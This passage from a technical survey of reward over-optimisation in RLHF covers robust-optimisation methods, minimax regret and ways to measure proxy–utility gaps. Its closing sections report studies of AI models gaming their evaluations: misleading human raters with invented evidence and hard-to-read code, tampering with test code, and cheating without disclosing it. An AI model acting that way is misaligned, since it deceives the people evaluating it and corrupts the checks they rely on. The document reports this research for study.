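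The condition is very strong, because if the ranking is right, the greedy policy always gives the best response, so it has no regret and neither hedge can improve on it. The theorem shows that DRRO discards less of a good proxy's information than DRO does, but not that it protects better against a bad one. For example, if the proxy ranks A above B, but A is worth 1.0 and B is really worth 1.3, the greedy policy gets 1.00, DRRO gets 1.09 and DRO gets 1.15.

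A second comparison uses the weighted ambiguity set from the previous section, with a budget of ε, and does not require a correct ranking. Let π° be the policy with the highest true utility among those near the reference policy. DRO's regret is at most 2ε times the largest ratio of a response's probability under π° to its share of the data. DRRO's bound replaces that probability with the difference between the response's probabilities under π° and under any other policy that could plausibly be best.

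Suppose response C makes up 1% of the data. If π° gives C 10% of the time and every plausible competitor gives it between 9% and 11%, the DRO bound is about 20ε and the DRRO bound can be as low as 2ε. An error in C's score affects all these policies almost equally, so it mostly cancels out in the regret. But if π° never gives C and a plausible competitor gives it 10% of the time, the DRRO bound is at least 20ε and the DRO bound may be only about 2ε. The result therefore favours DRRO only when the plausible competitors resemble the best policy.

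### A bonus inside GRPO

To train a language model this way, Wang and colleagues work out how the objective changes with each response's probability. The resulting update is the ordinary RLHF update, except that the response with the highest value of r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ gets a bonus of δ.

This cautious method adds a bonus to the reward of the response with the highest value. In the three-response example, the values under a greedy policy are 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, so B gets the bonus. This raises B's score to 1.3, and training moves probability from A to B. Once B has more than 30% of the probability, A has the higher value and gets the bonus instead. The policy settles where the two values are equal, with 70% on A and 30% on B.

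GRPO draws a group of responses to each prompt (16 in the main experiment), and the response that should get the bonus is probably not among them. Wang and colleagues therefore share the bonus among responses in proportion to exp( (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) / τ ), where the temperature τ controls how evenly the bonus is spread, and estimate the shares from the group. The rest of GRPO stays the same. This adds little computation because the model already computes the probabilities when it writes the responses.

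They prove that sharing the bonus changes the objective by at most τ · log n, where n is the number of possible responses. This guarantee is too weak to be useful for a language model. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and responses of up to 128 tokens, log n is about 1,500. The experiment used τ = 2, so the bound is about 3,000 points of reward, while training raised the proxy reward by less than 3 points at each method's best stage.

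The choice of ambiguity set also has a practical motive. If the limit applied to the sum of squared errors, for example, the bonus for one response would depend on how the policy divides its probability among all the others, most of which are not in the group. Limiting the sum of absolute errors avoids this. Limiting the largest error also avoids it and leads to the same policies, since a total budget of 0.5 has the same effect as allowing every score to be wrong by up to 0.25.

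Wang and colleagues set the budget to a multiple of the KL divergence from the reference policy, so that it allows for larger errors as the policy drifts during training. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also causes drift that affects neither proxy nor gold scores, so this budget may grow faster than the error does.

### The experiment

The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the prompts came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. A separate reward model served as the gold model and labelled 20,000 pairs of responses, which Wang and colleagues used to fine-tune a proxy with about 184 million parameters. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs. Every method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds. The table gives average improvements over the starting policy, measured when the gold reward was highest.

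| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| DRRO, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

DRRO had the highest peak, but only when the bonus was shared. Giving the whole bonus to one sampled response did slightly worse than plain PPO or GRPO. At the default budget of 40, this bonus is so large that the other responses' scores hardly affect the update. All the methods can still get worse after drifting too far, so DRRO training still needs to stop in time.

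Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other proxies. When the proxy agreed with the gold model on only 73.6% of pairs, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods differed more. When it agreed on 95.2%, the methods performed similarly because there was little error to guard against. The researchers conclude that DRRO is most useful when a proxy is informative but clearly imperfect.

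### Weaknesses of the evidence

The gold model is a small reward model that also labelled the proxy's training data, and no people judged the responses. The main experiment therefore cannot detect errors the two models share.

Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to configure DRRO. They propose setting the initial budget by comparing proxy and gold scores on a small sample, and they tuned the other settings on held-out prompts that the gold model scored. They tried 20 combinations of budget growth and temperature for the best-performing version but report no similar search for PPO or GRPO, so some of DRRO's 0.16 advantage over GRPO may come from the tuning. The published peak scores also have no margins of error. The best rate of budget growth was the highest they tried, so a higher one might work better. A developer without a gold model would need another way to set the budget.

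DRO used a fixed budget, while the best DRRO version used a growing one. The DRRO version that gave the whole bonus to one response is probably the fairer comparison. It scored 1.17 against DRO's 0.79, so the regret-based method still did much better.

The poor results for ensembles are weak evidence about ensembles in general, because the five members were small language encoders such as DistilBERT, each with fewer parameters than the single proxy that PPO and GRPO used. Averaging five weaker reward models need not beat using one stronger model. Coste and colleagues, who reported large benefits from ensembles, compared them with a single model of the same kind as the ensemble members.

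The most serious doubt is about how the algorithm handles probabilities. A complete response has such a tiny probability that the term δπᵢ would have no effect. Wang and colleagues therefore rescale the probabilities to add up to one within each group, and adjust the budget to match. They justify this by assuming that all responses are about equally likely, which is far from true.

The published formula is very sensitive to such differences. With a budget of 40, τ = 2 and 16 responses with equal scores and probabilities, each response gets a bonus of 2.5. If one of the 16 is a million times less likely than the others, all the bonuses fall below 0.0001. A gap this large can easily arise, because a response of 100 tokens becomes a million times less likely if each token is on average 13% less likely. Unless the code departs from the formula, the bonus may often be close to zero, which would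 make it unclear how much of the improvement over GRPO comes from the theory.

### Options that nobody chooses

The oldest objection to minimax regret, made by the statistician Herman Chernoff in 1954, is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even when the new option is not chosen. This violates the principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should not switch to coffee because juice is also available.

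DRRO violates this principle too. In the three-response example, its best policy gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. If we add a response D with a proxy reward of 0.68, the best policy never gives D, but it now gives A 76% of the time and B 24%. D matters because the adversary can raise its reward to 1.18. Sometimes giving D would limit the regret from D, but giving A more often is a better way to do so because it raises the policy's own reward. The worst-case reward of a policy, by contrast, does not depend on responses that it never gives.

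Minimax regret can also lead to circular preferences. Suppose three options have the following values in three scenarios.

| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If only X and Y are available, the largest regret is 1 for X and 2 for Y, so the rule picks X. By the same reasoning, it picks Y over Z and Z over X.

Anderson and Zachary warn that when a planner chooses between competing firms' projects, a firm could submit one it does not expect to win in order to change which of the others does. They also doubt that avoiding probabilities makes the decision less arbitrary, because a few extreme scenarios can determine the answer. The three-response example has two such scenarios, one that raises A's reward by 0.5 and one that raises B's.

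Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, replies that a decision-maker wants to do well with the available options and need not care about consistency across hypothetical sets of options. Manski adds that Chernoff found the behaviour of minimax regret unreasonable but never showed that it leads to worse results. The only rule Manski would impose on everyone who has no probabilities to work with is never to choose an option if another is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one.

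This reply is convincing when the menu is fixed. The possible responses to a prompt are fixed in theory, but the algorithm uses only the 16 it samples, and a response's bonus depends on which others are in the sample. Ordinary GRPO has a similar dependence because it compares each score with the group's average.

Another reply is to weaken the principle. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, derives minimax regret from axioms and treats violations of independence as a sign that the decision-maker perceives ambiguity. Anderson and Zachary explain that one of Stoye's axioms requires independence only from options that do not beat the best existing option in any scenario. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar condition for a version of minimax regret in which decisions stay consistent as data arrive.

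Under this weaker principle, gibberish with a low enough score cannot affect the choice. In the three-response example, a new response can matter only if raising its reward by δ would put it above A's score of 1.0. With δ = 0.5 its score has to be above 0.5, but with δ = 1 any score above zero could be enough. A larger budget therefore also makes the policy depend on more of the responses it never gives.

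## Should a reward model be fitted for accuracy or for the decision it guides?

Robust optimisation takes a fitted reward model as given and makes the policy more cautious. A developer could instead change how the reward model is fitted. The usual method chooses the model under which the recorded comparisons are most probable, which favours a model that predicts well across the whole dataset. But the developer uses the model's scores to choose responses, and a model that predicts comparisons well can still lead to the wrong choice.

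### High accuracy, wrong choice

Suppose a prompt has five possible responses, A to E, with true utilities of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A reward model we call the "swapping model" swaps the scores of A and B but scores the rest correctly. It ranks nine of the ten pairs of responses correctly, but its top response is B. A second, the "reversing model", gives A the top score and reverses the order of the rest, so its scores are 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. It correctly ranks only the four pairs that include A, yet its top response is the best one.

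The table gives the average true utility that each model produces if the reference policy gives all five responses equally often.

| Use of the scores | Swapping model (9 of 10 pairs right) | Reversing model (4 of 10 pairs right) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Choose between two different responses | 3.90 | 3.00 |
| Train with β = 5 | 3.34 | 3.04 |
| Train with β = 1 | 4.05 | 3.73 |
| Train with β = 0.5 | 4.10 | 4.48 |
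| Always give the top response | 4.00 | 5.00 |

The swapping model is better for every β above about 0.7. The whole ranking matters under gentle optimisation, because the policy still gives every response fairly often, but only the top of the ranking matters under strong optimisation. The better reward model therefore depends on how hard the developer means to optimise. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the term objective mismatch for this kind of problem, where developers fit a model for one purpose and use it for another.

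### Training on regret

Operations researchers face the same problem when they predict costs and then optimise. A delivery firm, for example, predicts the travel time on each road and computes the quickest route. Firms usually fit such predictions by minimising squared error. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, judge a prediction by the decision it leads to:

loss(ĉ, c) = c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c).

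Here c is the list of actual costs, ĉ is the predicted list, and w* gives the lowest-cost decision for any list of costs. The loss is therefore the regret, which is the extra actual cost of choosing a decision using ĉ instead of c. Suppose two roads actually take 10 and 12 minutes.

| Predicted times | Squared error | Road chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9 and 11.8 | 3.65 | Slower | 2 |
| 30 and 50 | 1,844 | Faster | 0 |

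The regret loss is hard to train on. If the prediction for the faster road falls gradually from 11.9, the regret stays at 2 until the two predictions are equal and then drops to 0. Gradient-based training has no slope to follow, because the loss is flat except where it jumps. Minimising it exactly can also be NP-hard, because yes-or-no classification is a special case.

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore minimise a surrogate, the SPO+ loss:

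max over w of [ (c − 2ĉ) · w ] + 2ĉ · w*(c) − c · w*(c).

The surrogate loss is never lower than the regret. It is also convex, so when the predictions are linear in the model's parameters, training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. For the two roads, the loss equals max(0, 2 − 2g), where g is the predicted advantage of the faster road in minutes. The prediction of 11.9 and 11.8 has g = −0.1 and a surrogate loss of 2.2. The loss falls steadily as g rises and reaches zero at g = 1. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still uses this surrogate, for the same reason.

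With unlimited data and no restriction on the prediction model, minimising SPO+ leads to the best decisions under mild conditions, chiefly that costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean. Least squares does too, even without the symmetry, so fitting for accuracy is enough when the model can represent the truth.

The regret loss helps when the prediction model can't represent the true costs. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with 20 observations of two roads whose costs follow curves, which they approximate with straight lines. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so choosing the road with the lower predicted cost gives the wrong answer over part of the range. The lines fitted for regret look nothing like the data, but they cross in the right place and always lead to the right choice. In larger shortest-path experiments, the benefit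 of SPO+ generally grew as the prediction model described the costs less accurately.

In RLHF, the cost of a response is its negative reward. If the only decision were between two responses, and every mistake lost the same amount of reward, regret would be proportional to the error rate and accuracy would be the right target. The Bradley–Terry fit minimises the logistic loss, a standard surrogate for the error rate. The usual reward model is therefore already fitted for a decision, but for a choice between two responses rather than among the thousands that a policy could give.

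Training a reward model on regret is also difficult in practice, because it requires knowing how good every option actually was in each past case. A delivery firm can record travel times, but nobody can record the true utility of every possible response.

### Learned simulators and learned preferences

Developers of robots and other control systems often train a policy inside a learned simulator, and the policy may exploit the simulator's mistakes. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial event that a policy learns to repeat. They choose the simulator M̂ that solves

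minimise over M̂: max over π of | V_M(π) − V_M̂(π) |,

where V_M(π) is the policy's value in the real environment and V_M̂(π) its value in the simulator. If the largest gap is ε, the policy that does best in the simulator has a disappointment of at most ε. Its regret is at most 2ε, because the simulator can overrate that policy by ε and underrate the truly best one by ε.

A simulator can meet this criterion without full predictive accuracy. For example, it can leave out the static on a television in the background, because the static doesn't affect any policy's value. But getting the best policy's value right is not enough, since a simulator that does only that could be badly wrong about every other policy, much as the reversing model is wrong about B to E.

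Dann and colleagues prove that finding the worst gap is equivalent to a reinforcement learning problem whose reward is an estimate of the simulator's error at each step. A developer can therefore train a policy to find errors, collect real data there, and refit the simulator. In their experiments, this reduced prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best real performance.

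They propose the same framework for reward hacking in RLHF. If all possible policies are considered, the largest gap in value for one prompt is the reward model's largest error on any response, and nobody could check that across all possible text. Developers would therefore have to restrict the search to policies that training might plausibly reach, and pay people to judge what it found.

Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026), in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, fit their model by maximum likelihood, as is usual, but have it predict how preferences vary, not just a single average. Their example is a ride-hailing company whose drivers don't always follow the recommended route. The company fits the model to past route choices, uses it to simulate many possible sets of preferences, and assigns drivers to riders to limit the average cost in the worst 5% of cases.

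On simulated road networks, this reduced the squared difference between forecast and actual average cost by a factor of 2.4 to 114, compared with a method that knew the drivers' true average preferences but ignored the variation among drivers. Knowing the average was not enough because drivers with different preferences take different routes. However, this result concerns forecast accuracy, not regret. The squared difference also counts early arrivals as errors, and some competing methods with poor forecasts seldom produced late arrivals.

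### Accurate reward models that train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues' finding that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy has precedents. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions at length. They saved reward models at many stages of fitting, with accuracies from 44% to 77%, and used them to reward relevance, factuality or completeness. In all three cases, reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies.

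This is weak evidence, because the three other reward models used to score the policies were hardly more accurate (69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%) than the best reward models under test. A policy could therefore lose points for a good response that those models scored wrongly. Chen and colleagues also compared the top result across many reward models with the result from the single most accurate one. Because of the optimizer's curse, that comparison favours the larger group even if accuracy makes no difference.

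*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a better-supported explanation of how an accurate reward model can be poor to train on. It studies reward variance, the variance of r̂ over the current policy's responses to a prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reward variance depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. A reward model that scores them 0.50 and 0.51 in the right order is perfectly accurate, but its reward variance is only 0.000025. With scores of 0 and 1, the variance would be 0.25.

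When the variance is low, every response earns nearly the same reward, so training has little reason to prefer one over another. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

( average reward variance )^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. This holds for both the proxy reward and the true utility. Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance, but it is not an easy remedy because it also amplifies the noise from estimating the gradient on a limited sample. In preliminary tests, it did not change the pattern.

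A second theorem concerns a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each of n responses. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow. There is also one that ranks at most 2/n of the pairs correctly but makes progress fast, because it scores one good response far above all the others. The reversing model, with five responses, has exactly this accuracy of 2/5, but its top score would have to be further above the rest to match the model in the theorem.

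To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and measured its true reward with a gold reward model. They fitted five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. They put all scores on a common scale. The table gives the correlation between each property of a reward model and the rise in true reward after one pass through the prompts.

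| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The perfectly accurate proxy with compressed scores raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. The negative correlations may not hold generally, since there were only six reward models and the researchers had designed one to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

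The advantage was also temporary, because with longer training on a proxy, true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In a further experiment with public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most, but this gain didn't carry over to true reward. No single reward model was best for all the policies. Variance therefore mainly affects how fast training changes a policy, while accuracy determines whether the change is an improvement. Best-of-n involves no gradual training, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

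### The case for learning first and deciding later

Gans argues that developers should generally keep preferences out of the fitting stage. On this view, a model should learn calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the responses it rates 80% likely to be acceptable, about 80% are. The developer applies preferences afterwards, when deciding how to use the probabilities. Gans calls this the separation principle.

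Suppose a company screens its chatbot's responses, 70% of which are acceptable. Showing an unacceptable response does 7 units of harm, and withholding an acceptable one does 3. The company should then show a response only if it is at least 7 / (7 + 3) = 70% likely to be acceptable. It could fit a scorer that weights both kinds of error equally and then apply this threshold, or it could account for the harms during fitting by giving one kind of error more weight.

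With perfect learning, the neutral and weighted scorers lead to the same decisions. In practice, factors such as regularisation and a shortage of data limit how much a model learns. Under Gans's assumptions, weighting errors by their consequences during training reduces the benefit of drawing fine distinctions, so the model draws fewer of them. For example, the neutral scorer might divide responses into two equal groups, one 50% acceptable and the other 90%, while the weighted scorer's groups are 60% and 80% acceptable.

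| Method | Cost of withholding the lower group | Cost of showing the higher group | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral scorer, then threshold | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Weighted scorer | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| No scorer | – | – | 2.1 |

Later adjustments cannot recover the distinctions that the weighted scorer has lost. Gans proves that the neutral scorer does at least as well for every decision about the same outcome, whatever the losses from errors. The proof relies on the fact that more informative probabilities never make results worse, on average, for someone who can adapt the decision to them.

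The theorem requires an outcome with two values, such as acceptable or not, and fitted models that can be ranked by how informative they are, which is often impossible with richer outcomes. It also requires that building in preferences reduces the value of extra information. For a common weighted loss, this holds only if neither weight exceeds 1. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 meet this condition, but weights of 1.4 and 0.6 do not, even though their ratio is the same, because larger weights make fitting the data count for more relative to regularisation.

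The theorem does not cover a policy that writes whole responses, so Gans analyses RLHF separately, as a way of building preferences into the policy itself. RLHF never lowers the expected value if the objective is fixed and the reward model is right. (In the three-response example of over-optimisation, the reward model was wrong.) The difficulty arises when the objective may change.

Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for caution, while response B scores 0.4 and 0.9. A developer who weights helpfulness at 0.7 and caution at 0.3 values A at 0.72 and B at 0.55, so strong training makes the policy give A almost always. For a customer who needs the opposite weights, A is worth 0.48 and B 0.75. A system that kept both responses available and chose between them afterwards would score 0.27 higher for that customer. Gans calls this loss a capability tax and proves that it occurs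 whenever training is strong enough and the two objectives have different best responses.

The comparison makes the alternative look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes a selector that knows the current objective and can find the best response the original policy could give. A real selector would use best-of-n with an imperfect proxy, and Gans accepts that RLHF can be better when drawing enough candidates takes too much compute.

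### When people cannot use the probabilities

The separation principle also assumes that whoever receives the probabilities uses them well. Gans cites a study of radiologists who received well-calibrated AI assessments but often overrode confident ones with their own less accurate judgements. To allow for this, Gans adds a cost of attention proportional to the information in the score, measured in bits.

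In the screening example, the neutral scorer provides 0.147 bits per response and the weighted scorer provides 0.035. If a human reviewer's attention costs 8 per bit, the total cost with the neutral scorer is 1.1 + 1.17 = 2.27, which is higher than the cost of 2.1 from ignoring it. The total with the weighted scorer is only 1.88, so it is more useful even though it is less informative. In this example, the weighted scorer is better whenever attention costs more than about 4.5 per bit, until attention costs so much that neither scorer is worth using.

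This exception applies only when reviewers must work with the scorer's raw output. A company could instead fit the neutral scorer and show reviewers a simple recommendation or a few risk bands, which would save their attention without losing information in training. The exception also matters little for a reward model whose scores go straight to a training algorithm.

### When each answer applies

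The regret loss and the separation principle rest on different assumptions about how learning goes wrong. In Gans's model, imperfect learning makes the probabilities less informative but leaves them calibrated. In the examples of Elmachtoub and Grigas, the model is too simple to be right everywhere, so the developer must choose where it will be wrong. Fitting for regret makes sense when a model this simple serves one stable decision and the developer can observe the real costs, as a delivery firm can.

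Fitting for accuracy is safer when the decision may change. If a new safety rule forbids response A in the five-response example, the swapping model still leads to B, the best remaining response, while the reversing model leads to E, the worst.

Developers may reuse an RLHF reward model with different policies and strengths of optimisation, and they cannot observe true utility. Both facts favour fitting for accuracy. But reward models cannot be accurate everywhere, which favours fitting for the decision. A reasonable compromise is to keep the usual likelihood but also train on comparisons of the policy's own responses, as in repeated rounds of RLHF.

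The experiment by Razin and colleagues illustrates the trade-off. They fitted one reward model only on the policy's own responses and another only on the existing dataset. The first ranked 66.0% of pairs of the policy's responses correctly, compared with 58.7% for the second, and its reward variance was twice as high. On the dataset's responses, the first model was less accurate, at 63.0% compared with 76.2%.

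## Measuring the gap in practice

Setting a budget δ and deciding when to stop training both depend on how far the proxy reward is from true utility. The relevant error is the one on the trained policy's own responses, where the reward model has the least data. Errors on the reference policy's responses are easier to measure but can be misleading.

For the earlier prompt, response C has a score of 5 but a true value of 0, and the scores for responses A and B are correct.

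| Policy | Chance of C | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy π₀ | 1.0% | 0.05 |
| Trained, β = 5 | 2.0% | 0.1 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 24.7% | 1.2 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 89.5% | 4.5 |

Every row uses the same reward model with a different policy. A developer who checked 100 responses from π₀ would have a 37% chance of never seeing C, and therefore of finding no errors.

Regret is harder to measure than disappointment because it depends on the best available policy, which nobody knows. But comparing the chosen policy with any alternative gives a lower bound on regret. If an earlier checkpoint has a true utility 0.3 units higher than the final one, regret is at least 0.3. A developer can therefore show that regret is large, but not that it is small.

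### Win rates instead of reward units

Outside a worked example, a disappointment of 1.2 units means very little, because preference comparisons don't fix the zero or the unit of the scores. A rise of 2 points may be a large improvement on one reward model and a trivial one on another.

Developers often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed alternative, such as π₀. A win rate of 50% means that judges prefer neither overall, whatever reward model the developer used.

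Win rates also provide a usable scale for measuring disappointment. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 2 points above its rival should win 88% of comparisons. If raters choose it only 60% of the time, the disappointment is 28 percentage points. Stiennon and colleagues compared predicted win rates with their labellers' choices in this way.

A win rate gives a narrow win the same weight as a disastrous loss. Suppose a new policy is better than the old one by 1 unit on 90% of prompts and worse by 20 units on the other 10%. It wins about 66% of comparisons, although its average utility is 1.1 units lower. Ranks discard even more information, but they are enough for choosing between a few saved versions of a model.

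### Four instruments

There are four main ways to check a trained policy, and each misses something different.

| Instrument | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second reward model | Errors that only the first reward model makes | Errors that both models learned from similar judgements |
| Fresh human comparisons | High-scoring responses that people dislike | Mistakes that raters don't notice |
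| Outcomes with a checkable answer | Wrong answers that look right | Anything the check leaves out, including some ways of cheating on it |
| User outcomes over time | Harm that appears only after someone acts on a response | Rare harm and harm to people other than the user |

A second reward model is the cheapest of the four and can score every response. If its scores fall while the first model's keep rising, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the developer has a clear warning. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may be exploiting an error that both models share.

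### Do reward-model benchmarks predict results?

Developers often choose reward models by their scores on a benchmark, so it matters whether those scores predict how good the trained policy will be. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* with this question in mind. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the risk that the benchmark overlaps with the tests developers later use on the trained policy.

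One part of the benchmark covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and by more than the correct colours' scores differ from each other. Otherwise, training may push the policy towards "red" over "green" more strongly than towards right answers over wrong ones.

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on its predecessor. Their scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results but predicted PPO results less well. A high-scoring reward model could still produce a much worse policy if the two were built on different families of language model. Malik and colleagues conclude that choosing the top-ranked reward model does not ensure a good result.

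*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports weaker correlations for benchmarks that test whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark's ranking of reward models and their ranking by results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-n results | Correlation with PPO results |
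|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The new benchmark has the highest correlation, but 0.37 is still low. The unrounded values are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the comparison involved only six reward models. With six, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, the new benchmark scored above 0.9 and the other two about 0.7, so the result also depends on the measure of agreement.

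Researchers often don't report this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy can be expected to predict the trained policy's performance only imperfectly, because training keeps changing the responses and accuracy doesn't measure the reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied. A benchmark score is useful for ruling out bad reward models, but it can't replace testing the trained policy.

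### Asking people again

Fresh human comparisons of the trained policy's responses avoid the errors of reward models, but they are noisy. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If both raters are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, each picks the better response about 84% of the time. A policy that is truly better on 60% of prompts would then win only about 57% of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so small improvements are easy to miss.

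Adding raters reduces noise but not the mistakes that raters share. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that two people's verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63, while the correlation between people's verdicts and the program's actual correctness was only 0.49.

The study mainly tested whether RLHF makes people worse at judging a model, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

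The researchers trained the models with PPO on rewards meant to resemble human judgement. For the reading questions, they tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

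Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. They did not know which model produced each output, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Readers had three minutes per answer, and programmers had ten.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
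|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty cannot explain the increase. A lack of effort cannot explain it either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

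The trained models had become better at making wrong answers look right. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their programs were harder to read, which forced the raters to rely on tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find.

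*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique in ICLR Blogposts, questions how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. It reports that the code for the reading task cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received no part of the passage, so they could reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

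The critics reran one of the three cases, the reading task with the general reward model. With a newer language model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign of reward hacking. With the newer model and cut passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the proxy reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The original result was therefore fragile, and the cut passages were not its only cause.

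The ICLR Blogposts critique weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people, and the true effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. But the critique did not repeat the human study, in which people approved more wrong outputs from models trained to win approval. That result still matters for measurement, because if a policy does learn to exploit raters' weaknesses, evaluating it with similar raters will make the gap look smaller than it is.

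### Answers that a program can check

Wen and colleagues could detect the problem only because they knew the right answers. The programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each, which caught mistakes that the raters' few tests missed. Checkable answers are therefore a good way to audit human judgement, as long as the developer does not train on the same checks.

Tests have limited coverage, since a test of whether a program works does not measure whether anyone can maintain it. Models can also cheat on tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluates the result. The models took these shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases.

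The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably disclose this when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models in tests of hacking ability, with 475 runs each. Some models searched the web for answers, and others attacked systems outside the task.

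Hiding some of the tests from the model may not be enough to catch cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents programming tasks in which a model could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or editing the test file. Hidden tests added very little to the detection of cheating. A language model used as a judge worked well in clear cases, but using one reintroduces a learned judge with errors of its own.

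### What happens to users later

The most direct measure of true utility is whether a response helped the person who used it. A developer might ask whether a program still works a month later, or whether a visa application succeeded. A user's rating records only their reaction at the time. The GPT-4o update shows how misleading such ratings can be. ICLR Blogposts distinguishes user ratings from the judgements of paid annotators, and notes that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

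To learn whether a new policy caused better outcomes, a developer has to assign users to the old and new policies at random, because people who choose the new one may differ in other ways. The trial also has to be large. Each group needs about 25,000 users for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 80% to 81%. The developer may have replaced the policy by the time the results arrive.

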